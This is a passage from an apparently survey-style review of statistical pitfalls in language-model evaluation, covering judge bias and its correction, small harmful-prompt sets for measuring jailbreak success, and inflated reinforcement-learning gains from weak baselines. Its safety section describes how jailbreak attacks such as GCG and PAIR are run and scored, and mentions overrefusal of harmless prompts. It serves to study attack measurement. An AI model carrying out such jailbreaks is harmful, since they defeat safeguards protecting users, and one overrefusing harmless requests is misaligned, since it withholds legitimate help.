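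Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. Arawjo tested this defense with simulations for evalstats, a Python package for analyzing evaluation results. Each simulation started with human scores for two or more groups that did not truly differ. Arawjo then created judge scores by adding random noise and a bias to the human scores, such as a shift that favored one group or a preference for length. Arawjo ran an ordinary significance test on the judge scores, and any significant result was a false positive. The simulations covered nine types of test across 2,046 scenarios, with 200 repetitions each. Arawjo sorted the results by how well the judge agreed with the human scores.

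The average false-positive rate was 15% to 17%, depending on the test, instead of the intended 5%. On five-point ratings, the rate was highest when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers commonly call almost perfect agreement. It returned to normal only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate kept rising with the correlation between judge and humans. On yes/no verdicts, higher agreement did mean fewer false positives, but in one case the rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect).

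Reducing a judge's noise can increase false findings, because noise hides bias. In the most severe setting simulated, the judge favors one of two groups of 200 answers by 0.3 standard deviations of the human scores. If the judge's noise is twice as large as the spread of the human scores, its correlation with people is about 0.45 and 27% of studies find a false difference. Reducing the noise to half that spread raises the correlation to 0.89, but it also makes the bias easier to detect, and the false-positive rate rises to 77%.

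The simulations show that high agreement can't rule out a harmful bias, but they don't show that good judges are usually the most dangerous or that teams should prefer worse ones. Arawjo varied noise and bias independently, but a judge with less noise may well have less bias too, in which case the real risk could fall as agreement rises.

### A well-validated judge with a false result

Arawjo's demonstration uses real scores in an invented study of student writing. The data are 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The imaginary researcher doesn't know this and follows the usual advice. Six judges from six providers score each essay, guided by examples from a separate set, and the researcher averages their scores. Two people then rate 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing the topic. Their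 agreement with the judges is 0.66 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which many papers would call substantial.

A test on the judges' scores finds a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly. The largest gap Arawjo reports is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale. On average, the judges had rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low, and 860 essays were enough to make errors of that size look statistically significant. Averaging six judges didn't remove the error because they shared it, a weakness CyclicJudge also has.

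Arawjo picked topics with nearly equal human scores, so the example can't show how often this kind of error occurs. It also compares different essays, while an alignment paper compares two models on the same prompts. But a method that changes the style of a model's answers could cause the same kind of error. The checks in the example are also more thorough than those in the preference-optimization papers described earlier.

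### Subtracting the judge's measured error

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the result instead of merely to defend the judge. The judge scores everything, people label a small random part, and the team subtracts the judge's average error on that part:

corrected mean = judge's mean on the unlabeled answers − average of (judge's score − human score) on the labeled answers

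*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for yes/no verdicts and gives its variance. In simpler notation, with n unlabeled and m labeled answers,

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where p is the judge's win rate, d is the share of answers on which judge and human disagree, and b is the judge's average error.

Suppose a judge scores 550 answers and people label a random 50 of them. On the other 500, the judge gives a win rate of 46%. On the 50 labeled answers, the judge counts 24 wins and people count 21. They disagree on nine answers: the judge wrongly counts six as wins and three as losses. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by 3/50, or 6 points, and the corrected win rate is 46% − 6% = 40%. With a disagreement rate of d = 0.18 and an average error of b = 0.06, the standard error of the corrected rate is √(0.2484/500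 + 0.1764/50), or 6.3 points.

The judge's own figure of 46% has a standard error of only 2.2 points, but that doesn't account for the judge's bias. The 50 human labels alone would give 42% with a standard error of 7.0 points. The 500 extra judgments therefore add little precision, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 50 labels.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1. If the judge is poor, the weight falls toward 0 and the result approaches the human-only estimate. In the example, the best weight is about 0.58, which gives a win rate of 40.8% and a standard error of 5.5 points. Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

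effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

Here N is the total number of judged answers and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.41, and the 50 labels give the same precision as 80 labels would without the judge.

In Arawjo's simulations, this correction lowered the average false-positive rate to between 4% and 5% across all nine tests. In the essay example, it gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the labeled essays 300 times, the corrected analysis produced a publishable false finding in 3.7% of draws.

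The correction can also reveal a real gain. In a synthetic example with 60 items, Arawjo gave the judge a length bias that almost exactly hid a true improvement of 1.5 points. The raw scores differed by −0.08 points, while the corrected estimate, with 15 labels for each version, was +1.43. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of 60 redraws, so even a sizable gain was easy to miss with so few labels.

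Arawjo's package requires at least 15 human labels per condition to report corrected results and recommends at least 30. With so few labels, the estimated weight is unreliable, so the package repeatedly resamples the labeled answers. It moves the weight toward 1 if the resamples consistently show that the judge is informative and toward 0 if they don't, then widens the interval to allow for the remaining uncertainty in the weight. Arawjo considers a judge usually worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, where each human label is worth roughly 1.5 labels without a judge. Below 0.2, Arawjo recommends analyzing the human labels alone because the judge is too poor to help. For yes/no verdicts, these limits correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43.

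The correction requires people to label a random sample rather than the cases that look suspicious, and the team can't use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions. The package can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs, so it is awkward for studies with several training seeds.

### Labels for both models

A comparison of two methods usually needs human labels for both, because a judge may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two judges to grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen according to the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval −17.3 to −7.9) according to Mistral Large, one of the judges. Mistral Large could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with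 Qwen's.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that uses the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers, and it can beat human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. A team can reuse one model's error rates for another only if the rates are the same for both. When Fiedler labeled only one model in the Gemma and Qwen comparison and reused its rates for the other, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, by an estimated 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. Two variants of DPO would probably differ less in style than Gemma and Qwen, but nobody can know how a judge treats them without labels for both.

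Cost becomes a serious constraint again when a comparison needs human labels. If Wang's rule holds for human verdicts, people would have to label about 4,900 prompts for each of two methods to detect a 2-point gain. Adding unlimited verdicts from a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 for the difference between the methods would reduce that only to about 2,900. At the $0.30 per judgment that AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd workers, those labels would cost nearly $1,800 for both methods, and each further row in an ablation table would add almost $900. Using the judge alone on 4,700 prompts would cost about $117 for both methods at AlpacaEval's original price. Cost therefore better explains why papers leave judge bias uncorrected than why they judge too few prompts, although 30 to 50 human labels per method, enough to expose a large bias, would cost no more than $30 for both methods.

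## Reanalysis of safety results: small sets of harmful prompts

Safety papers usually report an attack success rate on a small set of harmful requests. Testing one request can take hundreds of times as much computing as answering a chat prompt, so cost may explain the small size of these sets better than it does for chat benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues argue in a position paper that noise and bias at every stage of safety testing make attacks and defenses hard to compare. Their evidence concerns alignment directly, but most of it compares attacks or finished models rather than two training methods applied to the same model.

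### How small the sets are

Most public sets contain between 100 and 500 harmful prompts. HarmBench has 400 and AdvBench has 520. Many papers use only part of a set, usually to save compute, to concentrate on difficult requests or to leave out badly written ones. Among Beyer and colleagues' examples, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) used 40 prompts, *AdvPrefix* (2025) used 50, *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) used 100 and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2025) used 159. Members of Beyer's team wrote the first and third. Researchers often give little or no explanation of how they chose their prompts.

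If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the standard error of its success rate is 4.1 percentage points, and Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. If another paper reports 58% for a different attack on a different set of 150 prompts, the 8-point difference has a standard error of 5.7 points and is not statistically significant. These calculations do not account for any difference between the tested prompts and the requests that matter in practice.

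By the earlier rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the smallest detectable gain near a success rate of 50% is 22 percentage points with 40 prompts, 20 with 50, 14 with 100 and 11 with 159. Using all 400 HarmBench prompts would lower this to 7 points.

Large organizations also end up with few prompts per question. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts selected from about 12,000, with 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Without any attack, the eight models together gave three unsafe answers to the violent-crime prompts out of 192 (1.56%). For a single model, one answer changes the rate for a kind of harm by about 4 percentage points. MLCommons withheld those single-model results because it could not yet give margins of error that covered both the judge's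 mistakes and the small sample. The paper doesn't cite cost as a reason for using 24 prompts, and says this sample is the easiest part of the benchmark to enlarge.

### What one prompt costs

In a chat test, each prompt requires one answer from the model and one judgment of that answer. An automated attack works on each harmful request separately and may query the model many times before it succeeds or stops.

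Beyer and colleagues measure the computation an attack requires in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, and writing one token takes one pass. GCG, a standard attack, needs 256,000 forward passes per request with its default settings, as many as the model would need to write about 500 answers of 500 tokens each. PAIR, an attack that requires less computation, needs up to 60 answers from the model under test and 60 texts from a second model. At 500 tokens each, these take up to 60,000 passes. PAIR also needs up to 60 verdicts from a judge.

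Detecting a 2-point difference requires 4,900 prompts, which with GCG would require 1.25 billion forward passes per model. Judging is a small part of the total cost, so cheaper judges would not help much. Cost is therefore a good reason for using too few prompts in the main comparison here, unlike in chat benchmarks.

Limited computing power does not justify small prompt sets in every kind of safety test, however. A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests, called overrefusal, and testing for this takes only one answer per prompt. Yet XSTest, a widely used set, has just 250 harmless prompts. A newer set, CoCoNot, has 1,306 similar prompts, but Beyer and colleagues found no paper on defenses that used it. They think even groups with little computing power can run large overrefusal tests.

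### Who pays for a private subset

A team that tests 50 prompts it chose itself saves money, but other teams can't compare their scores with its result. Later researchers who want a fair comparison have to rerun the older attack on their own prompts, and may first have to reimplement it or retrain a defense. Beyer and colleagues argue that choosing separate subsets therefore increases the total cost to the field.

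They give no figures for this, and rough arithmetic only partly supports them. Suppose a new paper tests its attack on 50 prompts and reruns five older attacks on the same 50, for a total of 300 attack runs. If every paper used all 400 HarmBench prompts, the new paper could copy the older scores, but it would need 400 runs for its own attack. Using its own subset therefore takes less computing if the paper reruns fewer than seven older attacks, or fewer than three if the subset has 100 prompts.

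The extra spending makes smaller gains detectable. When scores are near 50%, the smallest detectable gain is 20 points with 50 shared prompts. With 400 prompts, it falls to 7 points if the older papers published a result for each prompt, or 10 points if they published only overall scores, which rules out pairing.

Evaluation would cost least if everyone used the same 50 prompts, so the cost argument supports agreeing on a shared subset. Even then, researchers could reuse older scores only if they used the same target models, judge and settings. Those who move to newer models have to rerun the older attacks anyway.

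### OpenAI's results on public data

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method in which a model learns the text of OpenAI's safety rules and reasons about them before answering. OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper's main chart showed results on two public sets, StrongREJECT for harmful requests and XSTest for harmless ones.

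Beyer and colleagues estimated the scores of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by counting pixels in the chart, then tested the differences as if the two models had answered separate sets of prompts. They ran the same test on human grades from the appendix of OpenAI's paper.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 250 harmless prompts | 232 correct (92.8%) | 222 correct (88.8%) | 4.0 points | 0.12 |
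| StrongREJECT, 313 harmful prompts, automatic judge | 274 correct (87.5%) | 247 correct (78.9%) | 8.6 points | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human grading | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 0.38 |

OpenAI's claim requires o1 to be better on both sets. With the automatic judge, the StrongREJECT difference is highly significant, but the XSTest difference is inconclusive, so the public data alone don't establish the claim. Beyer and colleagues say OpenAI's overall findings remain sound because it also used larger internal test sets. A university team with only the public sets would not have had that additional evidence.

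OpenAI's chart had error bars, unlike most safety papers. The bars showed one standard deviation, estimated by recalculating each score on 1,000 random redraws of the data. If OpenAI redrew the prompts, the XSTest bars would have run from about 91.2% to 94.4% for o1 and from 86.8% to 90.8% for Claude. Bars of one standard deviation are only about half as long as a 95% interval, so the gap between the two models' bars does not prove a difference.

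The XSTest result may also be stronger than a p-value of 0.12 suggests, because both models answered the same prompts. Beyer and colleagues estimate that o1 failed on 18 of them and Claude on 28. If 12 of these failures were shared, roughly as Wang's rule predicts, then Claude alone failed on 16 prompts and o1 alone on 6. A paired test would then give a p-value of 0.03 by the usual formula and just over 0.05 by an exact calculation. Only prompt-level results would show how many failures the models shared.

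Human grading weakened the StrongREJECT result much more than concerns about sample size did. The automatic judge underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by 4.5, so most of o1's measured lead came from the judge's errors. If the true lead is 2 points, detecting it would take about 1,600 prompts, five times as many as StrongREJECT has. Even a clear lead would be weak evidence about the training method, because o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ in far more than how their developers taught them safety rules.

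### What more prompts would not fix

Choices that apply to the whole test can change a success rate as much as the choice of prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one 8B Llama model in several setups that a careful researcher might use, varying details such as the model's numerical precision and the template that wraps the user's message. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and was 47% without one.

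These figures come from only 100 prompts, so part of the 14-point range is due to chance. Among five equally effective setups, the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 7 points on average. Using more prompts would not remove the rest of the range, because a team normally uses one setup throughout. An attack's own settings also affect its score. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried nine settings of one attack on 100 HarmBench prompts. The highest success rate was 69%, and the average was 39.7%.

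Papers also count different things as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the scores don't show which attack is better.

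Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will wrongly count an attack as successful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. After 50 attempts per request, the measured success rate would be about 39% even if no attempt had succeeded. In the study's experiment on one model, one attack had a success rate of 64% and another had 32%. When both were limited to five answers per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. The limit also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could make, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

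Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on 5.27 million answers, which came from ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench prompts. One judge was stricter throughout, but the size of the difference depended on the attack and the model, and it reached 25% for some attacks. A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still bias the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model.

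Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for their five million answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which shares an author with their paper, includes human labels. It used only 100 HarmBench prompts so that its labeling budget could cover more attacks and models. People rated 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced part of the sample. That result probably understates how well judges do in a complete test, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had already marked as safe.

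A judge's error rates may differ between sets of answers. On 859 answers labeled by people, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, but it flagged only 18.65% of the benchmark's answers given under attack. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the safe answers there, so using the measured error rates to correct the published results would be a mistake.

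Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense. At the rate AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd workers, this would cost $30, though grading harmful material probably costs more. The check is still far cheaper than running a strong attack on thousands of extra prompts, and it would usually reveal a judge error as large as the 11 points for Claude.

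### The case for small sets

Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Large effects can be shown with few prompts. They cite a 2025 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the 95% Wilson interval starts at 93%, which is enough to show that the model is vulnerable. Small sets also let researchers try ideas quickly, and requiring large ones could shut out groups with little computing power. Progress doesn't always depend on precise measurement either, since image generation improved rapidly while researchers criticized its standard metrics.

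There is a strong case for using small sets to find vulnerabilities. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* is a good example, although it did not repeat the full experiment and does not claim statistical significance. It used an established subset of 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to remove near-duplicates, and adapted the attacks to the available computing power. One family of attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a check for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% according to a language model that judged whether the answers were useful. Prompt noise could not plausibly produce this 93-point gap. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 selected answers merely restated the request.

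The defense is much weaker for a paper that claims its training method lowers the success rate by 5 points. When the success rate is near 50%, a test with 50 prompts would detect a true difference of that size only about 11% of the time, and most of the significant results would greatly exaggerate the difference.

Beyer and colleagues propose that each new benchmark include a small, fixed development set alongside the full one. Researchers would use the small set for quick trials and ablations, and the full set for a paper's main claims. Having everyone use the same small set would remove much of the need to rerun older methods on new prompts. They acknowledge a risk that reviewers might start to accept small-set results as sufficient. They want the benchmark's documentation to state what each set can support, and reviewers to insist on the full set for main claims.

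The full set would also have to be larger than most current ones, since even 400 prompts can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. It could draw on the 12,000 public prompts that MLCommons started from. Most university groups still couldn't afford to run an attack like GCG on several thousand of them, but they could afford to send the prompts without an attack and to test for overrefusal.

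## Re-evaluation of released models: do published gains survive repeated testing?

Other researchers can check published scores by running several released checkpoints many times under one protocol (the same prompts, software and scoring). This requires no training, so most of the computation goes to generating answers. However, it can't measure how much results vary between training seeds, because developers usually release only one checkpoint per recipe, and that one may be the best of several.

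*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) repeatedly tested released models that were trained to solve mathematics problems rather than for alignment. Every problem has a known answer, so a program could score the responses without a judge.

### Twenty runs of nine models

Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three math tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American school competition), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500 (500 problems). Each run used a different seed, which controls only the random choice of words in the answers, so a model's 20 scores on a test differ only because of that randomness.

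The paper gives the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be right, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The largest one in the paper's main results is 9.0. The 15 points are probably the distance between a model's best and worst run, since 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15. Even so, a single run on AIME is weak evidence of a gain of a few points, because one problem is worth 3.3.

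Scores also depended on the testing protocol. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, changed average accuracy by up to 15 points. Running one model on five computer clusters gave AIME 2024 averages up to 8 points apart, while chance would typically produce a range of about 4. The original papers had used different software, temperatures and length limits, and between one and 64 answers per problem, so a baseline score copied from another paper is hard to interpret.

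### Spread between runs and standard error

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested a larger group of models, with settings tuned for each model. They ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three times on three larger tests. Other teams had made one group of these models by using reinforcement learning to further train R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1.

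The paper's opening chart compares the gains of these models with the spread of R1-Distill's scores. According to its caption, the gains "fall entirely within the variance range" of the base model, which suggests that the methods do not significantly outperform it. But the chart shows the spread of single runs, while the gains are differences between averages, which vary less. The standard error of a ten-run average is 1/√10, or about a third, of the standard deviation between runs.

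For Open-RS3, which scored 29.7 ± 4.6 on AIME 2024 against the base model's 28.7 ± 4.8, the gain is 1.0 point and its standard error is

√(4.8²/10 + 4.6²/10) = 2.1 points

For STILL-3, at 34.7 ± 5.5, the gain is 6.0 points and its standard error is

√(4.8²/10 + 5.5²/10) = 2.3 points

The next table shows the same calculation for five of the nine models in this group. Gains are measured relative to R1-Distill 1.5B, with standard errors in parentheses.

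| Model | AIME 2024 score ± spread of single runs | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (base) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | – |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 (2.1) | 2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |

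Open-RS3's measured gain could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 5 points. That range is inconsistent with the gains of 10 to 15 points that Open-RS3's developers reported on AIME and other tests. A small gain is still possible, because ten runs per model would reliably detect only a true difference of about 6 points or more.

STILL-3's gain has an interval of about 1 to 11 points and a p-value of 0.02, although Hochlehnert and colleagues describe it as not significant. With nine models compared to one baseline, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.006. STILL-3 fails that test, FastCuRL passes it and DeepScaleR passes narrowly.

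The spread of single runs is still useful to a team that can evaluate each model only once. Such a team would see R1-Distill outscore STILL-3 about one time in five and DeepScaleR about one time in seven, even though both models are better than R1-Distill on these problems.

### The same 30 problems or new ones

These standard errors cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same problems. They show that STILL-3 is probably better than its base model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The training is meant to improve competition mathematics in general, and a claim about that also has to allow for prompt noise, the variation that comes from which problems are on the test.

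The size of that noise depends on how much STILL-3's advantage varies from problem to problem, which can't be determined from the averages. As a rough guide, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that averaging many answers on HumanEval cut the standard error of a paired difference from 4 points to between 1 and 2, so prompt noise made up between a sixteenth and a quarter of the variance. If the same holds for AIME, prompt noise adds a standard error of 2.1 to 4.2 points for a set of 30 problems. Adding the 2.3 points from answer noise gives a combined standard error of 3.1 to 4.8 points. The gain of 6.0 is then between 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors, and its 95% interval includes zero. Repeating the test 100 times instead of ten would hardly help.

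AIME 2025 provides 30 more problems, and STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points on them. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on each year's problems. Its average gain over all 60 problems is 8.2 points. As an estimate of the gain on new problems, that average has a standard error of 2.2 to 3.4 points, so the gain probably extends beyond these two sets.

Hochlehnert and colleagues read the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as a sign of overfitting, meaning that models had improved at familiar tests rather than at mathematics. The evidence for this is weak for the models in the table. FastCuRL's gain was 2.9 points smaller on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but the standard error of that difference is also 2.9 points. The evidence is stronger for LIMR, a 7B model from a different group, which scored 10.0 points above its base model on AIME 2024 and 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. A plausible cause is contamination,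 where a model's training data contains the test questions, although two sets of 30 problems can differ in other ways. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to contamination.

After these corrections, the study still supports much of its criticism. The three Open-RS models showed no clear gain on AIME 2024, and the two L1 models scored below the base model, though their developers had trained them to write shorter answers. But the claim that all the gains could be due to chance is wrong, because some were far too large. OpenThinker, which learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, beat an ordinary chat model of the same size by more than 18 points in both years.

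### Baselines that were too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting model's score was too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning for this problem. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the developer's official figure or with the result from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu had also worked on. In most of the papers the reported baseline was much lower than the comparison score, and in several even the trained model scored below it. They did not run any models, although *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes their work as an attempted replication.

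In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning but replaced the usual reward for correct answers. One version rewarded each answer with 50% probability, whatever it contained. Another rewarded any answer inside a box, the format that the model's instructions request. Both versions raised the MATH-500 score, which surprised many researchers. The last column below shows the gain over the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the model before this training.

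| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over the paper's baseline (49.4%) | Gain over the retested baseline (64.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
| Random answers | 70.8% | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 points | −1.1 points |

The last column mixes two protocols, which is the main weakness of the essay's method. The original gains would be correct if the better protocol would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, but that seems unlikely. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to what Shao and colleagues reported after training on correct answers. The better protocol therefore seems to help the untrained model much more than trained ones. This comparison is indirect because the three models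 were trained differently from Shao and colleagues' models. A direct test would run Shao and colleagues' checkpoints and the base model under the same protocol.

The second example is *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated many times, and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model at 51.7% before this training. With that baseline, the gain would be 21.9 points instead of 37.6.

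Wang and colleagues investigated this themselves in an appendix. Rewarding the model for giving any answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong, brought it to 65.0%. Putting the training problem and a worked solution in the prompt, without any training, raised the 1.5B model to 59.0% and the 7B model from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training the 7B model on the problem brought it to 79.2%, which is 28.2 points above the reported baseline but 3.8 points above the better prompt. With 500 problems, 3.8 points is about two standard errors. They conclude that much, but not all, of the gain comes from correcting the format.

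Repetition is a more likely cause of the untrained 1.5B model's low score than scoring errors. About 40% of the model's responses ended in repetition, which can prevent it from reaching a final answer. The scoring program does not seem to have missed correct answers, since a second language model that looked for them anywhere in the text gave a score of 35.8%, almost the same as the program's 36.0%. Numerical precision also had an effect. A copy of the same untrained model that the training software had saved at higher precision scored 39.6%, but Wang and colleagues used the downloaded version as their baseline.

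They also saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and by default reported the one with the best average on the test sets. The untrained model has only one version to test, so this selection favours the trained model even when the protocol is otherwise fair.

### Why error bars don't show a low baseline

An error bar shows how much a score would vary if the researchers repeated the same procedure. If the procedure gives the untrained model an unsuitable prompt, every repetition has the same fault. At 49.4% on 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 54%, well below 64.3%. More problems or repetitions can't reduce this bias, which can produce a false gain of 15 points with a tiny p-value.

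A wrong checkpoint has the same effect. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), on training models for several languages, reports that an early comparison used a checkpoint from the previous pass through the training data instead of the one from which reinforcement learning had started. Correcting this cut a gain on AIME 2025 from 40.0 points to 1.5 and turned a small loss on MMLU into a gain of 9.5 points, so a faulty baseline can hide a real improvement as well as produce a false one. Matching nearly all the baseline scores had not revealed the mistake. The researchers found it in the recorded path of the model file.

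Weak baselines also occur outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the standard methods perform.

### The authors' response

The closest thing to a reply from the criticised authors is *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the Spurious Rewards team about how sensitive Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to its prompt. The team agrees that papers report different baselines because they use different prompts, and says its own findings hold across several prompts. It also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 21.4 points gained from training on random rewards.

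This finding supports both sides. It confirms that the original baseline was far below what the untrained model could do, but it also fits Shao and colleagues' argument that training brings out abilities the model already has. They had never claimed that random rewards teach mathematics, and they warned other researchers against testing only on Qwen models, since the same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Their February 2026 revision keeps the 21.4-point and 29.1-point gains, and its abstract says that such gains can arise without "genuine capability improvements". Their dispute with the essay is therefore mostly about what the baseline should be. If the question is whether training adds anything that a better prompt could not, the baseline has to be the untrained model with a good prompt.

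### One reader for both models

A later study, *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), avoided the essay's mixture of protocols. Lyu generated answers from released base models and their reinforcement-learning successors, then scored the same text in two ways. The first used answer-reading programs from public code, some of which read only what is inside a box. The second used one program that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text.

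In one example, the base model wrote that the correct answer was B, and the trained model wrote B in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model. Over 500 science questions, this program measured a gain of 30.6 points for the trained model over the base model, while a program that reads both forms measured a gain of 9.8.

Lyu combined results from four pairs of 7B models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points, so a change of format accounted for 82% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 87%). When language models instead of programs read the answers, the share was 77%. These are not shares of published gains, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests they were not designed for. The effect also nearly disappeared for a 32B pair trained with a different recipe.

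On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base models and the models trained from them put almost every answer in a box, and scoring the last box showed almost no gain from format. Errors in extracting answers therefore can't explain every inflated gain in mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues used a more flexible method of extracting answers and still found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 for the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

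### What carries over to preference optimization

Scores on the standard alignment tests don't swing as much between runs as scores on mathematics tests. A single score near 50% has a standard error of up to 9.1 points on AIME but only 1.8 on AlpacaEval. Repeated answers also seem to vary less in judged conversation than in mathematics, so ten runs would add less precision. However, mathematics tests are scored against exact answers, which avoids the judge bias that affects win rates.

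Low baselines are a more serious concern for alignment. A poor chat template or a tight length limit can hurt an untrained model's answers in conversation as well as in mathematics. Copying a baseline score from another paper is even riskier when the two papers used different judges. But the size of the problem in alignment papers is unknown. The mathematics results come mostly from Qwen models, whose scores are unusually easy to raise with a different prompt.

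There seems to be no comparable re-evaluation of preference-optimized models that tests many released checkpoints repeatedly and compares the results with the published gains. The closest is Qu and colleagues' Arena-Hard test of published DPO variants, but the low scores are hard to interpret because the judge had changed.

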